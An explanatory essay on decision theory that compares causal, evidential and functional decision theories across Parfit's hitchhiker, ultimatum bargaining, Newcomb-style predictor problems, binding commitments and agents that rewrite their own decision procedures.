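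Like a CDT agent, an evidential reasoner refuses to pay once it is in town. It already knows that it got the lift, so the news that it had paid would only mean that it was $1,000 poorer. Arbital's online guide, *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, explains that if the agent finds itself keeping the money, it concludes that the driver misread its face. The two theories disagree about correlations, but both fail here because they take the agent's arrival as given before comparing its options.

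An FDT agent pays. It considers what would happen if its decision procedure told it to keep the money once it reached the city, and concludes that the driver would probably have foreseen this and left it in the desert. An agent that pays is therefore more likely to have been rescued, even though the payment doesn't cause the rescue.

A causal decision theorist might reply that the driver is responding to the agent's face, and that an ideal causal reasoner would control its expression well enough to get the lift. Arbital answers that a real agent may not have such control, in which case the same reasoning determines both its expression in the desert and its behaviour in the city. The story also assumes that the agent can't make itself pay by resolving to. If it could, resolving to pay would cause the driver to help, and a causal reasoner would do it at once.

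Moral feeling may explain some of the story's appeal. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem when they can see that both are full. The payoffs are the same, since in each case the agent gives up $1,000 after receiving something worth $1 million because it was predicted to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may feel that refusing to pay would betray someone who had saved their life. A causal reasoner that valued keeping its word at more than $1,000 would also pay the driver, so people's intuitions about the case may partly reflect what they care about rather than how they think one should choose.

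Refusing to pay the driver follows from a view that Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, describes as natural to assume. On this view, an act can't change how one's life went before it, so the only reasons for or against it lie in how it would affect one's life from then on. Gauthier came to reject this view for promises but not for threats. Gauthier held that keeping a sincere promise can be rational if making it is to one's advantage, but that carrying out a failed threat is not rational.

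An FDT agent would both pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer, but there is a practical reason why paying the driver is easier to defend. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* explain that someone who makes a threat bears a loss if it fails, while someone who makes a promise bears a loss if it succeeds. A hitchhiker who pays the $1,000 has been rescued and is much better off than if it had never promised. Refusing to give in to blackmail is more like a threat, because an agent that refuses after the virus is out loses at least $150 million and gets nothing in return.

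### Bargaining

Agents have to divide the gains from a trade more often than they need a lift out of a desert. Arbital gives the example of a used car that is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to a buyer. No other car is for sale in the town, and nobody else wants to buy one. Any price between $5,000 and $8,000 leaves both better off, so they have to decide how to divide the $3,000 gain.

Economists study this problem with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split $10. If the other player, the responder, accepts, each gets the proposed amount. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A causal responder will accept a single cent, because a cent is better than nothing and its answer can't change the offer. A proposer who foresees this offers one cent and keeps $9.99.

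In Yudkowsky's example, the causal reasoner is the proposer. The responder follows a logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories that includes FDT, and the proposer knows that the responder will reject any offer below $9.99. The proposer treats this as a fixed fact, so it offers $9.99 and keeps one cent, because a lower offer would leave it with nothing.

The proposer ends up with a cent more than it started with, so it hasn't suffered a voluntary loss, but the responder has taken 99.9% of the gain. If the car's owner were a causal reasoner and the buyer bargained equally hard, the owner would get about $3 of the $3,000.

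An FDT proposer might refuse this demand, since a responder that has read a proposer's code may insist on $9.99 only because it has seen that the proposer will give in. The FDT proposer therefore considers how responders would react to each rule it could follow. If it offered whatever a stubborn responder demanded, responders that read its code would demand $9.99. If it never offered more than $5, a responder that demanded $9.99 would get nothing and would do better to accept $5. The FDT proposer can thus be willing to lose a cent against a responder that won't back down, because this policy gives other responders no reason to be stubborn.

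This reasoning works only if the responder's demand depends on a prediction of the proposer. Arbital compares a stubborn responder to a rock with "Reject all under $9" written on it. A real rock predicts nothing, so the number on it would be the same whatever rule the proposer followed. An FDT proposer would gain nothing by offering less and should offer $9. In practice, the proposer may have to guess whether it faces a rock or a responder pretending to be one.

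Arbital suggests a rule for agents that disagree about what is fair. A responder who thinks $5 is fair would accept any offer of $5 or more, and a lower offer of q dollars with probability (5 / (10 − q))^1.01. It would accept $4 about 83% of the time, so a proposer who tried to keep $6 would get slightly less than $5 on average and have no reason to try. If the proposer used the same rule, it would give in to a demand for $9.99 about half the time. The responder would average about $4.97 by making this demand, so it would do slightly better to ask for $5. The drawback is that both players sometimes get nothing. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has derived the fair amount from first principles.

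How well a causal reasoner does depends on whom it plays:

| Proposer | Responder | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoner | Causal reasoner | $9.99 | $0.01 |
| Causal reasoner | Rejects anything below $9.99 | $0.01 | $9.99 |
| Never offers more than $0.01 | Causal reasoner | $9.99 | $0.01 |
| Never offers more than $0.01 | Rejects anything below $9.99 | $0 | $0 |

A causal proposer facing a causal responder does as well as the most stubborn proposer could, because the rules let it make the only offer and the responder can't credibly threaten to reject it. A causal proposer does badly only when the responder's threat is credible, and two stubborn players do worst.

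The stakes are higher if the parties can also harm each other. Arbital adds a third move, a nuclear attack that takes 100 points from each side, to a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the game against a copy. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Two causal reasoners would both defect and get 1 point each, because the second player would never launch an attack that lost it 100 points. Suppose instead that the second player follows an LDT, and its code shows that it will defect if the first player cooperates and attack otherwise. A causal reasoner who moves first then cooperates and gets 0 points, while the second player gets 3. A causal reasoner who moved second couldn't make the same threat, because its opponent would know that it wouldn't carry it out.

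### How much depends on committing first

A causal reasoner would also like the advantage of a fixed response, and CDT allows it to seek one. A commitment is a step taken now that fixes what the agent will do later, even if it would then prefer something else. If the other party can see the commitment before moving, committing has good causal effects. Soares and Fallenstein note that a causal reasoner whose source code was about to be stolen would pay to bind itself to refuse blackmail. If it were building another agent to face the blackmailer, it would build one that refused.

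The table below shows how much a causal reasoner would gain from a free and fully visible commitment. In the hitchhiker case, the driver's predictions are still only 99% accurate.

| Situation | Without a commitment | With a commitment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | Loses $100 million | Loses nothing | $100 million |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Loses $990,000 on average | Loses $10,990 on average | $979,010 |
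| Responding to a causal proposer | Gets $0.01 | Gets $9.99 | $9.98 |

Much of the disadvantage therefore comes from being unable to commit in time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that commitments take foresight and may cost money, whereas an FDT agent acts as it would have committed to act. They also argue that if it is rational to commit to doing something, it should be rational to do it without the commitment. Some causal decision theorists disagree, holding that an agent can rationally want to bind itself today and escape tomorrow. A commitment would have to withstand this change of mind. If the researcher released the virus by mistake against a causal reasoner bound to refuse, the reasoner would pay up to $50 million to be free to give in.

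Allan Gibbard, who helped to develop CDT, rejects acting as though one had committed first. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) considers the rule of judging each strategy by what would happen if the opponent had correctly foreseen it. Following this rule, he writes, means acting "as if you were choosing first, when in fact you aren't". In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. If both follow the rule, each drives straight on, expecting the other to have foreseen this and to swerve, so they crash.

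Gibbard compares this mistake to wishful thinking about a sum. Someone who is reliable at arithmetic has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. They can reasonably think that if they are going to mark $130, $130 is the right answer, but this is no reason to mark $130 instead of $125. Similarly, an agent may be right that if it is going to refuse blackmail, nobody will have threatened it, but it doesn't follow that it should refuse once somebody has.

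The comparison with arithmetic is not decisive against FDT, because the researcher's decision to release the virus depends on a model of the agent's reasoning, while the total of two prizes doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. An FDT agent wouldn't treat the total as if it did. The game of chicken is a more serious problem. Two identical FDT drivers would realise that they must make the same move, so they would not choose to crash. But if their decision procedures differ, each may expect the other to adapt, and FDT alone doesn't settle which of them should.

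A causal reasoner's preferences can partly substitute for a commitment. Schwarz points out that a proud person who would rather bring a blackmailer down than submit has a causal reason to refuse, and that a blackmailer who knows this will leave them alone. In Counterfactual Blackmail, with damage of exactly $150 million, the agent would refuse if it valued the researcher's ruin at more than $50 million. A responder in the ultimatum game would reject a one-cent offer if its resentment of the offer outweighed the value of a cent. Such preferences also have a drawback, since an agent that wants revenge will take it even when that deters nobody.

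Preferences and commitments don't help if the other party can't see them or has already fixed its move. The critics argue that the problem would remain even if a causal reasoner could rewrite itself. They say it would not guard against someone who had copied its original code, and that stubborn bargainers would make the same demands of the rewritten version.

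## The defence that careful causal reasoning is not exploited

Many causal decision theorists deny that a careful causal reasoner would buy either of the seller's boxes in the Adversarial Offer. In an older reply to Newcomb's problem, which predates this fairly recent one, they accept that causal reasoners end up with less money but deny that this counts against them.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

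One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Lewis replied that the million was never there for two-boxers to take. The philosopher James Joyce gave a similar answer in 1999, which Oesterheld and Conitzer summarise as saying that CDT makes the best of the situation and EDT does not. Schwarz adds that even a one-boxer who went home with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000.

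Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, replaces the predictor with an observer who puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. Every month, a blue-eyed agent takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The blue-eyed agent is far richer but could have had another $1,000 each month by taking both boxes, whereas the green-eyed agent could not have done better. Wells thinks a predictor who relies on a brain scan similarly rewards people for a neural property they already have. The comparison is closest when that property would be the same however the agent reasoned, and weaker when the predictor runs the agent's code.

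*Escaping the Cycle* (Gallow 2022) supports the causal side with an example in which an agent takes one of two boxes, L or M, on behalf of an orphan called Oliver. M always holds $10 more than L. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $100 in L and $110 in M if she forecast L, or nothing in L and $10 in M if she forecast M. An evidential reasoner values L at 0.9 × $100 = $90 and M at 0.1 × $110 + 0.9 × $10 = $20, so it takes L, even though Oliver can see into the boxes and begs it to take M. If Oliver told it what he saw, it would take M, which it expects to be worth only $20. It would therefore give up $60 of his money to keep him quiet, since that still leaves an expected $30. Gallow doubts that a rational agent would treat Oliver like this.

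Lewis did not think the causal answer should convince everybody. It should convince one-boxers only if they have to admit that a predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality is. Lewis tried to imagine a predictor who leaves a million for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational, and found the story contradictory. Once a reliable predictor announces a million for some choice, making that choice is excellent news, so EDT counts it as rational. Lewis called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently keep treating foreseeable riches as a sign of good judgement.

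Schwarz traces the standoff to a disagreement about when two agents face the same choice. If a host offers causal theorists a five-star menu and evidential theorists a choice of rotten meat or stale bread, everyone agrees that the causal theorists' better dinner is no evidence for their theory. They disagree about Newcomb's problem because causal theorists compare agents who face the same box contents, among whom two-boxers do better, while evidential theorists compare agents who have the same information, among whom one-boxers do better. Schwarz knows of no neutral argument for either method. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also concludes that comparing riches does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

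Evidential reasoners sometimes end up poorer than causal reasoners. Schwarz recalls a bet devised by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius on a baseball game that the Yankees win 90% of the time. Backing the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and backing the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent chooses, a perfect predictor tells it whether its bet will win. An evidential reasoner who is told it will win prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and one who is told it will lose prefers losing $1 to losing $2. It therefore always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while the causal reasoner backs the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

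Wells aims for a case in which nobody can blame the difference on unequal opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a bill for $4,000. The agent may take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor, whom we may suppose perfect, has forecast which it will do and has set a light:

| | Forecast was that it would take the box free | Forecast was that it would pay |
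|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | Coin toss sets the light |
| Box holds the bill | Coin toss sets the light | Light off |

If the light is on, paying for the box is a sign that it holds the cheque, for a net gain of $3,000. Taking the box free is worth only about $2,667, because there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box free −$4,000. An evidential reasoner that looks at the light therefore pays for the box either way. It foresees this waste, so it will pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light. It then takes the box free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal reasoner looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average.

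In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) gives another case in which EDT predictably does worse over a series of choices. He also remarks that, for almost any two theories, each beats the other in some cases.

### Fair problems and voluntary losses

Critics of CDT count a problem against a theory only if the problem is fair, meaning that the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do, not on which theory it follows or where it came from. The online entry *fair problem class* gives an unfair example, in which an agent gets $10 for choosing X over Y if it did so because X comes first in the alphabet, but nothing if it chose X because it wanted the money. Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds to what the agent will choose, not to how it reaches the choice.

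This standard is less strict than the equal opportunity that Wells demands. Newcomb's problem counts as fair under it even though one-boxers and two-boxers are usually offered different sums, so a causal theorist can accept the standard and still say that two-boxers had worse options.

The same answer works badly for the Adversarial Offer, where every buyer can keep his dollar by refusing. A buyer who was predicted to refuse has slightly better options, because both boxes are full, but that doesn't explain the causal reasoner's loss. He takes the best available option in Newcomb's problem, but here he takes the worst one three times out of four.

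The philosopher Adam Elga makes fun of the causal answer in the dialogue *Newcomb University*. Causey, an expert in avoiding electric shocks, agrees that only the experts put their fingers in certain outlets and get shocks, while children, animals and first-year students are safe. Causey has just discovered that the outlets one floor up are ordinary, and regrets having put fingers in those unnecessarily.

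### Why no purchase is stable

A causal theorist can try to show that a causal reasoner would not incur the buyer's loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer values the boxes using the probabilities he held before deciding. Schwarz writes in *Decision problems without equilibria* that he knows of nobody who has defended this form of CDT, and suggests calling it "strawman CDT". He requires an act to be best according to the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice. By the time the buyer reaches for box 1, he knows he is reaching for it, which is evidence about what the seller predicted.

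A ratifiable choice is one that still looks best by causal reasoning once the agent knows that it will make it. Schwarz's post *Back to ratificationism?* recalls that adding this condition to CDT was a popular response to unstable cases in the early 1980s. Two-boxing meets it, since an agent that knows it will take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty and still prefers $1,000 to nothing. None of the buyer's three options does:

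| The buyer knows that he will | Box 1 is worth, after its price | Box 2 is worth, after its price | Buying nothing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | At least $1.25 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | At least $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy nothing | At least $1.25 | At least $1.25 | $0 |

Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled how an agent might reach such a state. The agent compares its options, leans towards whichever looks better, revises its beliefs about what it will do, and compares them again. Suppose the buyer is 90% inclined to take box 1, and that the seller, when she is wrong, predicts the other box. He then gives box 1 a 30% chance of being full and box 2 a 70% chance, so he leans towards box 2. He stops shifting only when he is equally inclined to both. Each box then has a 50% chance of holding $3, so he expects to gain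 $0.50 from buying either one.

Something still has to break the tie, and Schwarz treats the outcome as a matter of chance from the buyer's point of view. If the seller cannot foresee it, the buyer is as likely to take the full box, gaining $2, as the empty one, losing $1. His expected gain is therefore 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. (If the seller forecast that he would buy nothing, both boxes are full and he gains $2.) The seller loses what the buyer gains, and an evidential reasoner who declines gets nothing. Because the buyer expects on Monday to profit on Tuesday, Schwarz sees no reason for him to pay $0.20 to cancel the offer.

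This profit depends on changing the offer, which allowed the buyer no randomness that the seller could not predict. A seller who cannot predict how the buyer's indecision will end is right only half the time, not 75% of the time. Schwarz has therefore shown that a causal reasoner does well if the seller cannot predict his choice, but it is still disputed whether he can count on that.

Other recent defences of CDT also rely on beliefs that shift during deliberation. Elga argued in 2022 that no single set of beliefs would let a causal reasoner bet sensibly on a well-supported theory of the laws of nature and also take both boxes in a Newcomb problem built on those laws. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the prizes on offer change what an agent expects itself to do, so it need not have the same beliefs in both problems. The reply draws on the same work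 by Skyrms, though it addresses Elga's proof rather than the seller's offer.

### Sellers who foresee the indecision

A seller who has read a deterministic buyer's code can predict his choice, because the code includes whatever breaks the tie. A defender could say that such a program does not really follow CDT, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find that unsatisfactory because they want a theory that also advises predictable agents.

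Giving the buyer a coin that the seller cannot predict may not help, because by the ordinary causal calculation, tossing it is never better than buying whichever box looks more valuable. A causal reasoner would be willing to toss it only when the boxes look equally good, and even then could settle the tie alphabetically, which the seller can foresee.

The seller may also predict that the buyer will toss a coin, even if she can't predict how it will land. Suppose she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. If the buyer knows he will toss the coin, he expects two empty boxes and would rather keep his dollar, but if he knows he will keep it, he expects two full boxes and would rather buy one. Again he has no ratifiable choice. This seller may not make any money, though, because a buyer who thinks she probably predicted a toss will expect empty boxes and decline to buy.

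She can do better by watching him choose. She fills the boxes according to her forecast of which box he will take, then removes the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing a coin would then cause the boxes to be empty, so a causal reasoner won't toss one, and the offer works as it did before.

Schwarz accepts that foresight of this kind undermines the stable indecision. If the seller is right 75% of the time about how the tie will break, remaining undecided is worth −$0.25. An evenly torn buyer still values each box at $0.50, so he would rather settle on one, but when he does, the other looks better. This difficulty doesn't appear in Skyrms's model because the value of indecision there is the average value of the options it lies between. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) makes the related complaint that earlier defences of CDT that ended in a "mixed" decision often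 depend on calculating expected utilities incorrectly.

In Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus, the man can pay a small fee, d, to let a coin choose his city. Survival is worth 10 and death nothing. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz works out how each reasoner does on average:

| Death can foresee | Undecided causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
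| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal reasoner does better in the first two cases and worse in the third. Schwarz points out that a causal reasoner who knows Death can foresee how his indecision will end won't be content to stay undecided. The reasoner won't be content to toss the coin either, because once he is sure he will toss it, going straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival without the fee.

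Schwarz considers several answers to a problem in which no option is stable. Every option might be forbidden, no option might be either permitted or forbidden, it might be indeterminate what is rational, or there might be a backup rule. For the Adversarial Offer, Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, and that the trouble disappears if this is right. But Schwarz could also understand someone who said that no option is permitted or forbidden. In that case, a buyer who expects to buy a box on Tuesday should pay $0.20 on Monday to avoid doing so. Schwarz is not sure how bad this would be, since CDT would not have endorsed buying the box.

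If there is no rational verdict on what the buyer should do, CDT doesn't recommend the losing purchase, but the buyer's money is no safer. He still has to respond to the seller's offer somehow, and if he tends to pick up a box, she profits. Schwarz is also uneasy about leaving such cases without a verdict, and would like decision theory to give instructions for building an ideal agent in as many situations as possible.

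Insisting on ratifiability can also lead to bad outcomes. In a case that Schwarz calls Dionysos in Damascus, an agent can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. The god Dionysos has predicted the agent's choice, probably correctly. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be waiting in that city with an unpleasantness worth −1. If he predicted Homs, the agent will face torture there, worth −20, and he will gas the other two cities, which is worth −25 to anyone in them. Only Homs is ratifiable, because an agent on its way there expects the other cities to be gassed, which would be worse than the torture. That agent will probably get −20, whereas one that went to Aleppo would probably get −1. Schwarz is unsure whether to accept this verdict or to allow an unratifiable choice.

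Neal defends CDT differently against predictors who are almost perfect. Neal thinks such a predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, so the agent could not tell whether it was the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box for the real participant. If the agent assigns probability s to being the simulation and wants the real participant to be rich, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 with probability s and loses $1,000 otherwise. Causal reasoning then favours one-boxing if s is above about 0.1%. This defence doesn't help a buyer facing a seller who is right 55% of the time, because the seller can be that accurate without simulating anybody.

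### Judging each box by the worst case

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest modifying CDT so that the buyer declines. Their original argument assumes that he assigns one exact probability to each forecast the seller might have made. He might instead assign each forecast a range of probabilities, and judge each option by its lowest expected value across those ranges.

Suppose he thinks each box's chance of being full is somewhere between 25% and 75%. Buying either box is then worth, at worst, 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Buying nothing is worth $0, so he keeps his dollar. The same rule leads him to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the chance that the opaque box is full, so its worst case is also $1,000 better.

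Such a buyer turns down two bets that, roughly, cannot both lose. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should always accept one bet from such a pair. Seamus Bradley, whom Oesterheld and Conitzer cite, argues that an agent with imprecise probabilities need not.

How well the rule protects him depends on how wide a range of probabilities he considers. If the seller is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in a box, he declines as long as he allows that the box might have only a 45% chance of being full, because at that chance it is worth 5.5 cents less than its $1 price. If his range runs only from 48% to 52%, the box is worth slightly more than $1 even in the worst case he considers, so he buys and loses money on average.

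### Gallow's cycle

Ratifiability does not help against a scheme in *Escaping the Cycle*, because the costly choice there is ratifiable. There are three boxes, A, B and C. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has forecast which box the agent will end up with and left that one empty. She has put $100 in the next box in the order A, B, C, A, and an invoice for $100 in the remaining one. The agent tells an assistant which box to fetch. The assistant then offers to fetch the next box instead for $60.

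Say that the agent asked for A. If it keeps A, there is an 80% chance that the predictor forecast A and a 10% chance of each of the others. Box B is then worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $70, or $10 after the fee, and A is worth nothing. Doing the same sums on the assumption that it switches gives the second row:

| The agent is going to | Keeping A is worth | Paying to switch to B is worth |
|---|---|---|
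| Keep A | $0 | $10 |
| Switch to B | −$70 | −$60 |

Switching looks $10 better in both rows, so a causal reasoner pays to switch even if it judges by its beliefs at the moment of choice. It spends $60 on a box that is worth nothing on average. Foreseeing the offer doesn't help, because a similar offer follows whichever box it names. An evidential reasoner values keeping A at $0 and switching at −$60, so it keeps A and breaks even.

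Gallow, who holds an unorthodox causal theory, concedes that causal reasoners cannot blame their environment here, because an agent that refused to switch would do better with the same money in the same boxes. Gallow compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each choose rationally ruin a shared resource. Spencer similarly likens an agent at two times to two prisoners.

Schwarz objects that no such tragedy can arise among people who all want only the greatest total, and the agent wants the same total at both stages. Schwarz's own explanation is that the setup disfavours causal reasoners in a subtler way than Newcomb's problem does. When the predictor expects agents to name box A first, evidential reasoners usually find it empty, while causal reasoners usually find the bill in it because she expects them to switch. Schwarz also observes that CDT has no stable answer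 about which box to name first. The puzzle therefore requires a predictor who can foresee a choice that rationality doesn't settle.

The explanation is less persuasive here than in Newcomb's problem, because everyone starts with one empty box, one that holds $100 and one that holds a bill. Schwarz grants that, strictly speaking, causal reasoners have no worse options than anyone else at the first stage. A causal reasoner could have named the box it ends up with and saved $60.

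Gallow adds that evidential reasoners also lose money in some series of choices, such as the one Wells describes. But causal theorists can't use Wells's case against EDT while dismissing the case against their own theory, since both rest on comparing what agents earn over a series of choices from the same starting position.

### Which causal reasoners lose money

Gallow's own theory does not protect the buyer. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) argues that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth it creates, not the wealth it ends up with. The agent compares two options by working out how much better each would seem than the other once chosen. If the buyer had chosen box 1, he would think he was 25 cents worse off than if he had declined. If he had declined, he would think he was at least $1.25 worse off than if he had bought box 1. Buying seems the smaller mistake, so he buys and the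 seller profits.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a version of CDT that follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. A buyer using this version would not pay the $0.20 on Monday, because planning to refuse both offers is 20 cents better whatever the boxes hold. If his only choice is Tuesday's, however, he has no earlier plan to follow, so he buys a box. Oddly, this version's choices can also depend on whether the agent had an unrelated decision to make earlier. Suppose that an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The agent would take one box, because on Thursday it would have wanted to commit to doing so. Without the peppermint decision, it might have had no earlier decision to plan from, in which case it would have taken both boxes.

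The average results below assume that the seller is right 75% of the time about the box the buyer finally takes, and that the worst-case reasoner considers a wide enough range of probabilities.

| How the causal reasoner chooses | Adversarial Offer | Gallow's cycle |
|---|---|---|
| By the beliefs it held before deliberating | Loses $0.25 | Loses $60 |
| Only ratifiable choices or stable indecision | No verdict | Loses $60 |
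| By Gallow's comparison | Loses $0.25 | Loses $60 |
| By the worst case in a range of probabilities | Loses nothing | Loses $60 |
| By a policy chosen in advance | Loses $0.25 | Loses nothing |

The worst-case rule fails in the cycle because switching looks $10 better under every set of probabilities the agent might have at that stage, and so in the worst case too. Choosing a policy in advance succeeds there because any plan that includes paying the fee is $60 worse than naming the final box at the start. An agent that judged whole policies by their worst case would lose nothing in either problem if its range of probabilities treated the boxes alike. It would still have to specify when its planning began, as the peppermint case shows.

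## The proposal to let a causal reasoner rewrite itself

An agent that can edit its own program may not need anyone to repair its decision theory, because it can work out by causal reasoning that a different program would serve it better and install that one. Soares and Fallenstein raise this as an objection to their own research, since designers would have little reason to perfect a decision theory that a capable system could improve for itself. They accept that a causal reasoner would remove many of its weaknesses this way, but argue that it would deliberately keep others.

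### Committing before the prediction

Causal decision theorists do not object to an agent committing itself to one-boxing early enough. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gathers the information for the forecast. In the first stage, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the opaque box, so it should commit itself to one-boxing. In the second, Burgess holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes. Schwarz calls the advice to commit beforehand uncontroversial in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. Schmied finds the same agreement about blackmail in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, and suggests that critics of CDT have been developing a theory of commitment rather than of decision.

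The reasoning is entirely causal, because the commitment changes the agent before the predictor examines it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, committing raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so a causal reasoner would pay up to $979,000 to do it.

Arbital gives an example in which the commitment can be undone. A causal reasoner pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. After the predictor leaves, the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100. It pays, because the boxes' contents are now fixed and it can gain $1,000 by taking both. If the predictor foresaw all this, the opaque box is empty and the agent ends up with $800, which is $200 less than if it had made no preparations.

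Philosophers call an irrevocable commitment of this kind binding. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) argues that it can save perfectly rational agents from some losses, including losses that don't involve predictors. In one of its cases, retold in *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them all to Eve within two minutes, one by one at ever shorter intervals. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10.

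Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so Eve gains by taking each piece, whatever she does about the rest. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first ten, she would have about 0.999 and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and colleagues blame Eve's loss on her inability to bind herself, not on the theory that guided her choices. Meacham turns this into a general principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The principle would also excuse causal reasoners' bad result in Newcomb's problem, because one that could bind itself in time would get the million. Meacham rejects the principle, comparing it to an earlier attempt to excuse bad results because they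 arise only for agents who can't choose at random.

Meacham also distinguishes two meanings of binding. It could be an extra option, available now, that leads straight to the outcome of a whole plan, or it could be willpower, the ability to stick to a plan when the time comes. Willpower doesn't help an agent that always follows CDT, since it can't carry out a plan that CDT will later recommend abandoning. Rewriting a program is an extra option in Meacham's sense, because the agent takes one act, which CDT recommends at the time, and a different program makes the later choices.

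In Schwarz's view, an agent that has bound itself to one-boxing has turned its future self into an automaton that carries out an earlier plan, so it doesn't decide to take one box. A two-boxer can therefore approve of the binding and still hold that nobody can rationally decide to one-box.

### The same choice at two times

To show where self-modification stops helping, Soares and Fallenstein give a causal reasoner two chances to rewrite itself before it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. The payoffs are the same as before.

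| Time | What happens | What a causal reasoner does |
|---|---|---|
| t=1 | The agent may rewrite itself | Rewrites itself to cooperate |
| t=2 | Someone copies the agent | |
| t=3 | Each copy may rewrite itself | Leaves itself as it is, if it did nothing at t=1 |
| t=4 | The copies play each other | Defects, if it did nothing at t=1 |

At t=1 there is only one agent, and any change it makes to its program will appear in both copies. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both copies cooperate and each gets 2. If it changes nothing, both defect and each gets 1. Rewriting causes the better result, so CDT recommends it.

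Suppose the agent misses that chance. At t=3 there are two agents, and neither can affect whether the other rewrites itself. Defecting still looks one point better whatever the other copy does, so the agent declines to rewrite itself. The other copy is identical, so it declines too. Each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had rewritten themselves.

The agent has the same goals at t=1 and t=3, and both times it tries to get as many points as it can. But the set of things its act can cause has changed by t=3. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A causal reasoner's target changes over time because its method starts from the present moment, which keeps moving. At t=1 the agent can foresee that its later self will pursue a different target, and it wants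 to prevent this.

An instruction to cooperate at t=4 would not be enough, because a copy that still used CDT for everything else would delete the instruction at t=3 to gain a point. The agent at t=1 must therefore also replace the rule that governs later rewriting. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal reasoner at time t would rewrite itself to choose, from then on, whatever would have been best according to its causal reasoning at time t. They add that evidential reasoners are unstable in a similar way.

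Arbital regards this instability as a serious objection to CDT, especially in computer science, where it means that a program's output conflicts with the program. It argues that no sufficiently advanced AI would keep using CDT for more than half a second. But a theory can recommend itself and still be absurd. Arbital's example is Alphabetical Decision Theory, which always picks the first option in alphabetical order and so would choose itself over Causal Decision Theory.

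### What the rewritten agent would do

Son-of-CDT is the program that a causal reasoner would replace itself with if it could rewrite its own code. In Arbital's example, a causal reasoner gains the power to edit its code at 7 a.m. and will face Newcomb's problem later that morning. If the predictor scans the agent's brain at 8 a.m. and makes a forecast at 9, the scan will pick up whatever the agent wrote at 7. The agent therefore writes a program that takes only the opaque box, because doing so causes that box to be full.

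If the predictor made the scan at 6 a.m., nothing the agent writes at 7 can change the scan. By the usual causal argument, a successor that takes both boxes will then get $1,000 more than one that takes only the opaque box. The agent therefore adds an exception to its new program, to take both boxes if the forecast rests on information from before 7.

The agent at 7 writes this exception even if the predictor can foresee the rewriting from the earlier scan and will therefore leave the box empty. It reasons about its program as a causal reasoner ordinarily reasons about the boxes, holding the forecast fixed and finding that the exception is worth $1,000 whatever the forecast was. If it expected the predictor to scan it again and revise the forecast, it would leave the exception out, because the new scan would depend on what it had written.

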